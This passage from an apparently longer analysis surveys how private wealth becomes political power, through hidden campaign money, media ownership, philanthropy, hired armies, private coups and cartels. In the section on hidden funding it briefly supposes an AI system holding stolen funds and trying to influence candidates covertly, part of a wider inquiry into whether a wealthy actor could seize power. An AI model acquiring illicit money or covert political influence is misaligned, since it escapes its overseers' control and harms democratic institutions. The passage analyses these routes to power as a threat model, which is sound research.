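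The electricity company FirstEnergy had much more control over what its money bought. It wanted Ohio to rescue two unprofitable nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary. FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a 501(c)(4) non-profit that the politician Larry Householder secretly controlled. Householder used some of the money to elect allies to the Ohio House, who helped make him its speaker in January 2019. That July the legislature passed a rescue worth about $1.3 billion, paid for by electricity customers. When opponents tried to force a public vote on the law, Generation Now paid for a campaign that helped stop them.

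For about a year, this came close to control over one law. The arrangement was hidden from voters, but executives, lobbyists and political aides knew about it, and the banks had records of the payments. Federal investigators obtained those records, used informants and recorded conversations, and arrested Householder in July 2020. FirstEnergy admitted its part and agreed to pay $230 million. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Ohio repealed the nuclear subsidies in 2021, before customers had paid for any of them, but the law's coal plant subsidies lasted until 2025.

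Hidden funding can therefore last for years if it is legal and supports an organisation that others are willing to run. It is much less secure if it depends on a corrupt bargain, because the people who carry out the bargain can testify. None of these spenders achieved more than influence or wealth defence for long. Anonymity also makes greater power harder to gain, because legislators can't fear or reward a donor they don't know about. The crypto industry's super PAC announced how much money it had available well before each election so that candidates would know. A spender who must stay hidden, such as an AI system with stolen funds, can't threaten candidates this way without giving investigators a lead.

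## Media ownership and philanthropy as means of influence

Campaign donors and lobbyists try to influence choices that voters or legislators are about to make. Rich people can also try to influence the beliefs behind those choices, by buying media outlets or by funding research and new policies through a foundation. A media outlet or foundation can outlast a campaign, and a profitable outlet pays for itself.

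### How economists measure persuasion

A channel can persuade many of its viewers and still barely affect an election if few people watch it. Economists therefore use the persuasion rate. It counts only people who received a message and would not otherwise have done what it urged, and gives the percentage of them who then did it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's *Persuasion* (2009) gives the formula

f = 100 × (y₁ − y₂) / [(e₁ − e₂) × (1 − y₀)].

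Group 1 is the target of the message and group 2 is a comparison group. In each group, e is the share of people who receive the message and y is the share who do what it asks. The share who would do it without the message is y₀.

Suppose a campaign's mailings raise turnout by one percentage point, when only 10 per cent of people receive a mailing and 80 per cent would have voted anyway. Out of every 100 people, 20 would have stayed at home, and only two of those received a mailing. The campaign persuaded one of those two to vote, so its persuasion rate is 50 per cent.

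The economists Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that this formula often overstates the true rate, so many published figures are probably too high.

### What Fox News did to votes

When Rupert Murdoch launched the conservative Fox News Channel in October 1996, his company had to negotiate with each local cable operator for a place on its system. Neighbouring towns got the channel in different years, often for reasons unrelated to politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), used these differences in timing to compare voting in 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox News. These towns had not been moving to the right before the channel arrived.

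Only about a third of households could get Fox News by 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan put its national effect at about 200,000 votes. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so they think Fox probably decided the election. They estimate that Fox persuaded 3 to 8 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican if the audience includes everyone who remembered watching in the past week, and 11 to 28 per cent if it includes only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time.

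Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) found in *Bias in Cable News* that nearly 40 per cent of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking Fox News actually had it. Correcting this error reduced the estimated effect to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

A different method uses the fact that people watch a channel more if it has a low number on their cable system. These numbers depended largely on when each system had space. A lower number led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox a week, and the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points among the viewers it drew in. The same method showed no clear effect for MSNBC, which became Fox's liberal rival.

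Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate that, without Fox, the Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The second figure is much less certain, because the model extrapolates from the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to the removal of the whole channel. Even if it is right, the effect was not large enough for the Republicans to win the 2008 election.

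David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, whose earlier work had found that campaign contact barely persuades anyone, paid regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of the rival channel CNN during September 2020. *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025) reports that these viewers became more supportive of voting by post than Fox viewers who received no offer, and less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers were shot. Most went back to Fox when the payments stopped, and most of the effects had faded within two months.

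Other outlets have had less effect than their owners might have hoped. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe an experiment that gave people in Virginia free subscriptions to either the liberal Washington Post or the conservative Washington Times before a 2005 election. Support for the Democrat rose among those who received the Post. It also seemed to rise among those who received the Times, though the increase was not statistically significant. Both papers may have reported news that made him look good.

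### What owners change, and whether the audience stays

An owner can change what an outlet broadcasts much more easily than what its audience thinks. In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large owner of American television stations with a conservative reputation, bought 14 more. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared the ten that produced their own news with rival stations in the same areas. After the purchase, the ten stations increased the share of airtime they gave to national politics by about three percentage points, a rise of about a quarter, mostly by reducing coverage of local politics. Their wording also moved closer to that of Republicans in Congress.

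Viewers do not seem to have wanted Sinclair's political coverage. Stations that Sinclair already owned had slightly smaller audiences than their local rivals, although any immediate loss at the stations it had just bought was too small to detect. Martin and McCrain suggest that most viewers stayed because they also watch local news for the weather, crime and sport. Sinclair's motives may have been partly commercial, since it could save money by producing one political segment for all its stations.

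Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2025), in *Media Consolidation*, found that the three largest owners of local stations changed local coverage in different directions, and that viewers again hardly responded. Coverage of local events and politics fell by about 10 per cent at stations Sinclair bought, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth.

These studies measured broadcasts and audience sizes, not what viewers came to believe. In *How Does Local TV News Change Viewers' Attitudes?* (2022), Matthew Levendusky found that people living in areas with a Sinclair station approved less of President Obama and were less likely to vote for Democratic presidential candidates.

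People who follow an outlet for its politics may be quicker to leave it. In October 2024 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and owner of the Washington Post, stopped the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. NPR reported that more than 250,000 people, about a tenth of the paper's subscribers, cancelled within days. After Fox projected on election night in 2020 that Biden had won Arizona, it lost viewers to Newsmax, a smaller rival. In messages disclosed in a later lawsuit, Fox presenters and executives worried about these losses while the channel broadcast false claims of election fraud. Fox paid $787.5 million to settle the case.

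An owner may therefore let the audience's politics determine an outlet's slant. Martin and Yurukoglu cite earlier research in which the politics of a newspaper's owner had little to do with its slant. They think Fox was different, since their model suggests that a more centrist channel would have attracted more viewers. But a smaller, more loyal audience can be more profitable if cable companies will pay more for the channel to keep those viewers as subscribers.

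### Berlusconi's television

Silvio Berlusconi, who became prime minister of Italy in 1994, is the best-known media owner to win national office. His television business needed political protection ten years before he ran. In the early 1980s he built the network later called Mediaset by buying local stations and showing the same programmes on all of them at once, which got round a law that limited private stations to local broadcasting. In October 1984 judges in three cities ordered the network's transmitters confiscated. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, who had long supported Berlusconi, issued an emergency decree that let it keep broadcasting.

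*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018) compared towns that could receive Mediaset by 1985 with similar towns that received it later, often because hills blocked the signal. The towns with early access gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and the difference lasted through five elections, until 2008. Mediaset showed almost entirely light entertainment and films and had no news programmes until 1991, so propaganda in those early years can't explain the difference.

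The effect was close to 10 points among people who had first received the channels before the age of 10 or after 55, the groups that watched the most television. Those who first received them as children later did worse on literacy and numeracy tests and took less interest in politics. Durante and colleagues suggest that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple language. The older viewers became attached to the channels and went on to watch their news programmes, which favoured him.

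One point is probably less than the network's full effect, because the comparison covers only a few extra years of access. But Berlusconi cannot have planned most of this effect, since by his own account he did not intend to enter politics until 1992 or 1993. He also lost the 1996 and 2006 elections while he owned the same channels.

As prime minister after 2001, Berlusconi also had influence over state television. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight found in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses* (2012) that news on the main public channel moved to the right. Some left-wing viewers responded by switching to another public channel that had stayed on the left.

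### Musk's purchase of Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following year. Users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a feed of posts that an algorithm selected for them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023.

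The algorithm changed the opinions of people who had previously used the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than similar users who stayed on that feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties did not change. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and less than half as many posts from news organisations, and it led some of them to follow conservative activists.

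Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on the opinions of people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because these users still saw posts from accounts the algorithm had led them to follow. They may also differ in other ways from people who had been using the chronological feed, because people had to choose that feed themselves and about a quarter of participants had done so.

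The experiment measured the effect of X's algorithm, not of Musk's ownership. Gauthier and colleagues note that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016. Yet Thomas Fujiwara, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz estimated in *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (2024) that Twitter as a whole had slightly lowered Trump's vote share in 2016 and 2020. These findings are compatible, since an algorithm can favour right-wing posts on a platform whose users mostly lean left.

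There is some evidence that Musk's own posts gained an advantage. In a 2024 paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of his posts rose by 138 per cent from about 13 July 2024, far more than views of other prominent accounts. But Musk endorsed Trump that day, after a gunman tried to kill Trump, and the endorsement would have drawn attention to Musk's posts anyway.

Many advertisers left X after Musk bought it, and by September 2024 the fund manager Fidelity valued its stake in the company at almost 80 per cent less than it had paid. Owning X also did not secure victory for Brad Schimel, a conservative judge whom Musk backed heavily for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court in April 2025 and who lost by about 55 to 45 per cent.

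### How foundations steer research and policy

A foundation can choose which questions to fund, train people who will later make decisions, and pay for small trial programmes that governments may copy. In the early 1960s, for example, the Ford Foundation funded anti-poverty programmes in a few American cities, and the federal government used them as a model for a national programme in 1964. But a foundation can't order scientists to reach a conclusion or a legislature to pass a law.

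The best evidence on training comes from an economics course for American federal judges, which began in 1976 with money from companies and conservative foundations. By 1990 about 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, compares judges' decisions before and after the course. After attending, judges ruled more conservatively in economic cases, decided against regulators more often and imposed longer prison sentences. Judges volunteered for the course, so it might have had less effect on those who did not attend.

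The Gates Foundation, which Bill Gates funded with his Microsoft fortune, shows how a donor can influence a public body by choosing which problems to fund. It gave the World Health Organization (WHO) about $830 million in 2022 and 2023, roughly a tenth of the agency's income. Only the United States and Germany gave more, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Member states' compulsory fees cover less than a fifth of the budget, and donors restrict most of the rest to particular purposes. Margaret Chan, then the WHO's director-general, told the New York Times in 2014 that these restrictions made her budget follow donors' interests.

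Much of the Gates Foundation's money for the WHO has gone to fighting polio. Its defenders can point to a fall of more than 99 per cent in cases since 1988, although most of that fall came before the foundation was a major donor. Critics worry more about its effect on independent advice. In 2007 the head of the WHO's malaria programme, Arata Kochi, complained in a memo that so many malaria researchers depended on the foundation that independent reviewers for their work were becoming hard to find.

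The Gates Foundation had a faster effect on American schools. In 2008 two advocates of common standards for mathematics and English asked Bill Gates for support. The foundation spent more than $200 million on what became the Common Core standards, including grants to teachers' unions and business groups that promoted them, the Washington Post reported in 2014. About 40 states had adopted the standards by the end of 2010. But the Obama administration was then offering states $4.35 billion in grants, about 20 times what the foundation spent, and favoured applicants that adopted such standards. Three states withdrew in 2014 after a political backlash, though some of their replacement standards were similar.

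The foundation also wanted schools to judge teachers by classroom observation and their pupils' progress, and to use the results in decisions about pay and dismissal. Three school districts and four charter school networks tried this from 2009, at a total cost of $575 million, of which the foundation paid about $212 million. In *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), Brian Stecher and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, compared these schools with similar ones and found no overall gain in pupils' test scores or graduation rates.

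Other schools were adopting similar reforms at the time, which could have hidden a benefit. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing states that changed their rules in different years, and also found no effect on pupils' results, on average. By then 44 states had introduced reforms of this kind, partly under federal pressure, so the foundation had got the policy it wanted almost everywhere without the improvement in schooling that the policy was supposed to produce.

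### Who pays for AI safety research

Private donors have also shaped the study of AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety and was for years the field's largest funder. Holden Karnofsky was one of its chief executives when he wrote his essay on how AI systems could defeat humanity, and Joseph Carlsmith was on its staff when he wrote his report on power-seeking AI. This support helps explain how they had time to develop their arguments in such detail, though it does not make those arguments wrong.

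The organisation has also sought influence over AI companies and governments. In 2017 it agreed to give OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In October 2023 Politico reported that the organisation was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that these advisers drew attention from existing harms, such as biased software, to speculative disasters. They also feared that strict licensing would protect leading AI companies, some of which had ties to the funder. Horizon denied pushing its advisers towards any particular policy.

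Defenders reply that governments and universities were spending very little on the subject when Open Philanthropy began funding it. Some prominent scientists who did not need its money, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have reached similar conclusions. Both sides could be right, since a donor can support an important, neglected subject and still have too much influence over which parts of it people study.

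Philanthropic influence did not secure lasting federal rules on AI. RAND, which received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI that October, according to Politico. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Buying an outlet compared with making grants

Buying an outlet usually works faster than philanthropy. Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, owned it by the end of October and could then change what users saw. The judges' course took about 14 years to reach 40 per cent of federal judges. The Common Core spread much more quickly, but only with the federal government's support.

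Ownership is also more visible than philanthropy. Most X users know that Musk owns the platform, so they can discount what they read there or leave. American foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, but few people would think to check who paid for an adviser's salary or a WHO programme. Grants may therefore suit someone who wants influence without much public attention, although recipients usually know where the money came from.

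An owner can lose an outlet suddenly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that NTV, the only major Russian television network that did not back the government's party in the 1999 election, had a persuasion rate of about 10 per cent. Within two years its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, had lost it to a state-controlled company. Even an owner who keeps an outlet may have to keep persuading the same people, since the effects in Broockman and Kalla's experiment faded.

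The effects of a grant can be harder to undo, even for the donor. Federal judges serve for life, so a judge who took the economics course at 45 might apply its ideas for another 30 years. Neither the donors who paid for the course nor a later president could dismiss a judge whose rulings they disliked.

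## Hired armies and privately financed coups

Campaign donors, lobbyists and media owners depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. A rich person could instead hire soldiers, who can force people to obey.

The main difficulty with hired armies is that soldiers who fight for one person's money may also accept someone else's. An army strong enough to take a country for its employer may also be strong enough to keep it.

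In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus, a rich senator, won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces. Army commanders on the frontiers refused to accept him. When one of them, Septimius Severus, marched on Rome, the guards did little to defend Julianus, and the Senate condemned him to death after a reign of 66 days.

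The risk that a hired commander will betray his employer depends on what loyalty and betrayal are worth to him. Suppose his contract is worth 10 to him, the country he could seize is worth 200, and he would lose 20 if he tried and failed. If he would succeed with probability p, betrayal is worth 200p − 20(1 − p) on average, which is more than 10 when p is above about 14 per cent. A state can threaten his life, his family and his land. If that raises his loss from failure to 500, betrayal is the better choice only when p is above about 73 per cent. To get the same effect, a private employer who can't punish him would have to raise his pay from 10 to about 140, most of what the country is worth. Autonomous weapons might one day let employers do without a hired commander, but so far every hired army has consisted of people.

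### How Italian cities hired soldiers

Between the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries, most Italian city-states came to rely on mercenaries. Their captains were called condottieri, after the *condotta*, or contract. Leeson and Piano (2020), in *The golden age of mercenaries*, describe contracts that usually lasted two to six months and fixed the number of soldiers, their weapons and their pay. In 1363, Florence agreed to pay two captains 150 florins a month to recruit and command 1,000 horsemen. Soldiers could also keep most of what they could carry off, including prisoners to ransom. Cities found these contracts hard to enforce because the mercenaries were their main armed force. Between wars, some companies made a living by threatening to plunder the countryside unless cities paid them to leave.

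In *The Prince*, written around 1513, the Florentine official Niccolò Machiavelli called mercenaries "useless and dangerous". He argued that an incompetent captain will lose the war, while a capable one will want power for himself. He left little room for evidence against this view. The English captain John Hawkwood spent his last years in Florence's service and died in 1394 without turning on the city, but Machiavelli argued that nobody could know whether he was loyal because he had never won a victory that would have put Florence at his mercy. The citizen militia that Machiavelli had organised for Florence as an alternative to mercenaries broke when Spanish troops attacked the nearby town of Prato in 1512.

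Many mercenaries served the same city for years. *The Florentine Army in the Age of the Companies of Adventure* (Caferro, 2017) uses Florence's pay records to show that the city repeatedly rehired captains it trusted. One Italian captain served for 16 years and several Germans for at least ten, always on contracts of a few months. The short contracts let officials drop bad soldiers. A 1337 code required foreign soldiers to name a guarantor who would answer for any fraud. Officials inspected the troops two days after paying them and deducted fines from their wages.

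These examples do not show what share of mercenaries were reliable, and one of them, the German captain Gottfried Roher, supports both sides. He served Florence continuously from 1334 to 1354, then joined a roving company that extorted a large bribe from the city. Some historians also doubt Machiavelli's claim that mercenaries ruined Italy. In his standard history, Michael Mallett blames the country's political divisions for its conquest by foreigners, according to a review, De Re Militari's *Mercenaries and their Masters*.

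Leeson and Piano ask why rulers kept hiring men they expected to rob them. Their answer is that armed citizens were more dangerous to an unpopular ruler, because citizens cared who governed their city. Foreigners might plunder or desert, but few wanted to govern a place whose politics, and often language, they did not know. In their model, a ruler with wealth w fills a share c of his army with citizens and the rest with mercenaries. A fraction g of citizens support him, and an army made up only of mercenaries would steal a fraction v of his wealth. He chooses c to maximise

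[1 − c(1 − g)] × w[1 − v(1 − c)].

The first part is his chance of staying in power and the second is the wealth he keeps. If v is 40 per cent, he should hire only mercenaries when fewer than a third of citizens support him, and use only citizens when more than about 71 per cent do. Leeson and Piano find that stable Venice mostly used citizens while faction-ridden Florence hired mercenaries. They compare only two cities, and Caferro shows that Florence also kept a substantial native infantry. But the model describes a rich outsider's position quite well, because someone with no supporters in a country has to rely on hired men and accept that they may steal from him.

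Cities also had ways of controlling captains that a private employer would lack. Venice gave its mercenaries land, pensions and citizenship so that they had something to lose. It also beheaded its general Carmagnola in 1432 when it began to doubt his loyalty. Florence executed Paolo Vitelli in 1499 without evidence of wrongdoing, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Machiavelli's take on mercenaries*.

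### Sforza and Wallenstein

When the duke of Milan died in 1447 without a legitimate son, leading citizens declared a republic and hired the captain Francesco Sforza to defend it against Venice. Sforza had married the duke's daughter and wanted the duchy for himself. He destroyed the Venetian army at Caravaggio in September 1448, and a month later he joined the Venetians in return for money and help in taking Milan.

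Venice soon began to fear Sforza too, and in 1449 it made a separate peace with Milan. By then he held several of the surrounding towns and could besiege the city on his own. In February 1450 starving citizens overthrew their government and let in Sforza, who distributed food. He ruled until his death in 1466 and left the duchy to his son.

The republic had offered Sforza pay, but it still fell. Sforza had money too, including support from the Florentine banker Cosimo de' Medici, but he also had an army loyal to him personally, a claim through his wife, and a good reputation among the Milanese because he had not ravaged their countryside.

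Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, commanded a much larger army and failed. He raised it for the Holy Roman Emperor, Ferdinand II, in 1625, with credit from the banker Hans de Witte and money extorted from occupied towns. It had more than 100,000 men at its height. By early 1634 he was negotiating with the emperor's enemies and had made his senior officers sign a pledge of loyalty to him. Historians still disagree about whether he planned treason or only wanted to force a peace.

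Ferdinand secretly dismissed Wallenstein, and when the news spread, most of the army stopped obeying Wallenstein. He fled to the border town of Eger, where a group of Irish and Scottish officers killed him on 25 February 1634. Ferdinand rewarded the killers with property confiscated from their victims' families, which he could do because he had the authority to decide who owned it.

### The East India Company in Bengal

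The English East India Company is the best evidence that a private organisation can take a country and keep it. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600, and later charters allowed it to raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. For its first 150 years it was mainly a trading business with a few fortified ports.

In June 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the East India Company's settlement at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook it early the next year with the Company's soldiers, part of a regiment of the king's army and a Royal Navy squadron. Siraj had made enemies of several of his own commanders and of the Jagat Seths, bankers who handled much of Bengal's revenue. They agreed with the Company to replace him with Mir Jafar, one of those commanders. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir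 Jafar kept his large part of Siraj's army out of the fighting, and fewer than 30 of Clive's men died.

The Company could buy this victory without a fortune because Mir Jafar's reward was the throne. He then paid the Company and its officials out of Bengal's treasury, and Clive alone received £234,000. The Company won again at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected these taxes to leave about £1.65 million a year after costs. They paid for Indian soldiers, who conquered more land to tax, and by the early nineteenth century the Company had about 200,000 troops. William Dalrymple argues in *The Anarchy* (2019) that loans from Indian bankers also helped it outlast its rivals.

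The Jagat Seths were far richer than most of the officers they conspired with, but they had no army. In 1763 Mir Jafar's successor, Mir Qasim, had the two heads of the family killed, and the East India Company later took over most of their government business.

The Company's officers could have tried to take Bengal for themselves, but most preferred to get rich and go home to Britain, where Parliament and the courts could reach them. They did cheat the Company. In 1766, many also threatened to resign together when Clive cut their allowances, but he arrested the leaders and brought in replacements.

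The Company's power over Bengal's rulers was decisive, and no Indian rival managed to reverse it, but the Company still depended on the British state that had chartered it. It nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a government loan of £1.4 million. Parliament regulated it in 1773, put a government board over it in 1784, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion among its Indian soldiers.

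### The Wagner Group

Russia's Wagner Group looked for a while like a modern private army. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich on government catering contracts. Wagner first fought in eastern Ukraine in 2014, when Russia was denying that its own forces were there. It later fought in Syria and several African countries, where companies linked to Prigozhin obtained oil, gold and diamond concessions.

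Most of what made Wagner strong came from the Russian state. President Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the state had paid about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, for Wagner's wages and bonuses over the previous year. He said this just after Wagner mutinied, when he wanted its fighters to believe they owed their pay to him. But other evidence also suggests that Wagner relied on the state. It recruited tens of thousands of convicts with promises of pardons, which only the state could grant. In early 2023 Prigozhin publicly accused the defence ministry of withholding ammunition, which shows how much he depended on the ministry.

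The mutiny began after the ministry ordered Wagner's men to sign contracts with it by 1 July 2023, which would have ended Prigozhin's independent command. On 23 June he announced a march against the ministry's leaders. His men occupied the army's headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft, and came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. Few soldiers tried to stop them, but no important general or governor joined them. Prigozhin turned back after a day in return for a promise that he could go to Belarus. Two months later he died in a plane crash that nobody has fully explained (Scavo, 2026, *Nei deserti la Russia scopre i limiti del conflitto per procura*).

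The state then took over much of the business. In Mali, Africa Corps, a force under the Kremlin's direct control, began replacing Wagner in January 2025 and officially started operations that June, according to Amnesty International's *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (allAfrica, 2026). But in the Central African Republic, after months of negotiations between the two governments, Wagner is to keep its security and business contracts while Africa Corps reduces its presence in the capital, according to Africa Intelligence's *Wagner and Africa Corps figure out how to work together* (2026).

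Wagner was private in that Prigozhin chose its commanders and profited from its foreign deals, but it depended on the government rather than his own fortune. Once he turned against the government, he had no other source of money, weapons or recruits on that scale. The mutiny is better evidence that a state can lose control of an army it pays for than that a billionaire can build one.

### Private coups

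Other plotters have tried to overthrow governments with very small hired forces. Many of the figures below are rough because plotters rarely keep honest records.

| Attempt | Backer | Cost | Men | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 1855–57 | Two American shipping magnates | $20,000 loan and free passage for recruits | 58 at first, over 2,000 later | William Walker became president, then surrendered | A local party invited him; neighbouring states drove him out |
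| Honduras, 1911 | Samuel Zemurray, banana trader | Unknown; Honduras reportedly repaid him $500,000 | Dozens at first, hundreds later | Government fell | A former president led it; the US brokered a settlement |
| Comoros, 1978 | Exiled former president and allies | Unknown | About 50 | Government fell | Unpopular ruler; France did not intervene |
| Comoros, 1995 | Unclear | Unknown | About 30 | Failed within days | France sent troops |
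| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | Foreign investors | About $3 million | About 85 | Arrested before the attack | Leaks; hostile states |
| Venezuela, 2020 | Not established | Unknown, but little | About 60 | Eight dead, the rest captured or scattered | Leaks; no local support |

William Walker was an American filibuster, then the term for someone who led a private invasion. One side in Nicaragua's civil war invited him in, and he made himself president in 1856. He confiscated the steamship company of Cornelius Vanderbilt, one of the richest men in America, and gave its business to two magnates who had helped him. Vanderbilt then helped Costa Rica capture the steamers that brought Walker's recruits. An alliance of Central American states besieged Walker, and he surrendered to the US Navy in May 1857. Vanderbilt's money was effective because Costa Rica already had an army in the field and a good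 reason to fight.

A plan by the US State Department and the bank J. P. Morgan to refinance Honduras's debts threatened Samuel Zemurray's tax exemptions there. He paid for a ship and weapons for Manuel Bonilla, a former president who still had followers, and the American mercenary Lee Christmas helped lead the attack. After they captured the port of La Ceiba in January 1911, the president accepted American mediation and resigned. Bonilla won the next election and gave Zemurray land and tax concessions. Zemurray converted money into a change of government, but he had no power to govern Honduras himself.

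Bob Denard, a French mercenary, landed in the Comoros islands in 1978 and restored Ahmed Abdallah as president, whom he had helped remove three years earlier. Denard then ran the presidential guard, largely with South African money. In 1989 someone shot Abdallah dead while Denard was in the room. France made Denard leave the islands, and a French court later acquitted him of the murder. In 1995 he returned with about 30 men and captured the president, but French troops forced him to surrender about a week later.

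The plot in Equatorial Guinea failed before anyone attacked. In March 2004 a plane carrying nearly 70 men stopped in Zimbabwe to collect weapons, and police arrested them and their leader, Simon Mann, a former British officer. South African intelligence had learned of the plan and warned the governments of Zimbabwe and Equatorial Guinea. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, later admitted helping to pay for a helicopter without checking what it was for.

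The Venezuelan raid was even less secret. A senior official had described the plot on television weeks earlier, and the Associated Press published details two days before the first boat arrived from Colombia. Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier, led the raid. It left eight people dead and more than a dozen in custody, according to The Straits Times' *US veteran flees ahead of US trial*. El País' *EE UU busca a un antiguo ‘boina verde’* (2026) attributes the failure to clumsiness, clashing egos and competing interests, and adds that nobody has established who was behind the plot. Opposition leader Juan Guaidó's office said he had known of the plan but had neither ordered nor paid for it, according to Gazeta's *Venezuela condena americanos por suposta ação para derrubar Maduro*.

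Nearly 200 American soldiers entered Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Excélsior's *Veterano de Estados Unidos acusado de complot contra Maduro*. The force was only about three times the size of Goudreau's, but it had the support of a superpower's aircraft, ships and intelligence services. Even so, Maduro's vice-president took over, and his party stayed in government.

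### Why most of these coups failed

A larger force is harder to keep secret. Suppose each recruit has a 2 per cent chance of giving a plot away. The chance that nobody does is 0.98ⁿ for n recruits, or about 67 per cent with 20 recruits and 20 per cent with 80. Even 80 people are too few to police a country, so the plotters need the country's own soldiers and officials to obey the new government almost at once.

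Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup tend to join the side they expect other soldiers to join. Officers who already command troops can make success look inevitable by seizing the radio station and announcing that the army is united. Foreign mercenaries who have just arrived are much less convincing. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts, about half of them successful. Most were by people inside the state.

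Bonilla and Abdallah had each governed their countries before and still had supporters, so soldiers and officials had someone familiar to obey. Both faced weak armies, and no powerful state fought to save their opponents. Walker had a local party behind him at first, but his position weakened when he tried to rule in his own name.

These cases are not a random sample, so they can't give a reliable success rate. Failed plots become famous through trials and captured documents, and plots abandoned early leave few records. A rich backer might also have secretly paid a country's own generals and succeeded, and historians would record only a military coup. Such a plot is probably more dangerous than a hired landing party because the generals already have soldiers who obey them, but the generals could also ignore the backer once they had won.

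### Buying protection

Rich people routinely buy protection. Meta spent more than $23 million on security for its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2023. South Africa has more than half a million active private security guards, roughly three times as many people as its police employ.

Protection is easier to buy because the guards and the state are usually on the same side. Guards only have to hold off burglars, kidnappers or assassins until the police arrive. A guard who steals a house does not become its legal owner, and his employer can have him arrested. An illegal business cannot call the police, so drug cartels must discipline their own gunmen. A billionaire's guards offer much less protection from the state, since few would fight the police to save their employer from a lawful arrest.

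Weak governments buy protection too. Sierra Leone hired the South African company Executive Outcomes in 1995 for about $35 million over 21 months. The company used a few hundred men and some helicopters to drive rebels away from the capital and recapture the main diamond fields. It left in January 1997, and Sierra Leone's soldiers overthrew the government that May. Papua New Guinea's government agreed in 1997 to pay the British company Sandline $36 million to help defeat separatists on the island of Bougainville. In response, the country's badly paid army rebelled, arrested the mercenaries and forced the prime minister to step aside.

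Mali's military government has bought protection from Russia without regaining control of the country. American intelligence reportedly estimated that the government paid Wagner $10.8 million a month, though Parens warns in *Russia’s Bumpy Road to El Dorado* that such claims are very hard to verify. Wagner never gained control of Mali's gold mines. According to allAfrica's *What Russia’s Africa Corps Is Actually Doing in Mali* (2026), Russia's Africa Corps now escorts fuel convoys through a jihadist blockade of the capital, reportedly in exchange for mining concessions and gold-refining deals.

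In late April 2026 jihadists and Tuareg separatists attacked several cities in Mali and killed the defence minister. Antena 3's *Mercenarii trimişi de Putin să lupte în Mali au fost alungaţi* reported that within about ten days Russia's Africa Corps had left the northern towns of Kidal and Tessalit and begun to withdraw from a third. Scavo argues that the Russians can guard a barracks, a convoy or a mine, but can't repair the relationship between the government and people in the north and centre, where the armed groups collect the taxes.

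## How drug cartels turn revenue into territorial control

Drug cartels protect their money with their own gunmen. Some have done this well enough to rule towns and rural districts inside countries with working armies. They are the best modern test of whether illicit money can become power even though governments may trace and confiscate it.

Nobody knows how much drug cartels earn. American officials estimated in 2008 that Mexican and Colombian traffickers earned between $18 billion and $39 billion a year from wholesale drug sales. In 2010, RAND estimated that Mexican traffickers grossed about $6.6 billion from exports to the United States.

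### Cash and bribes

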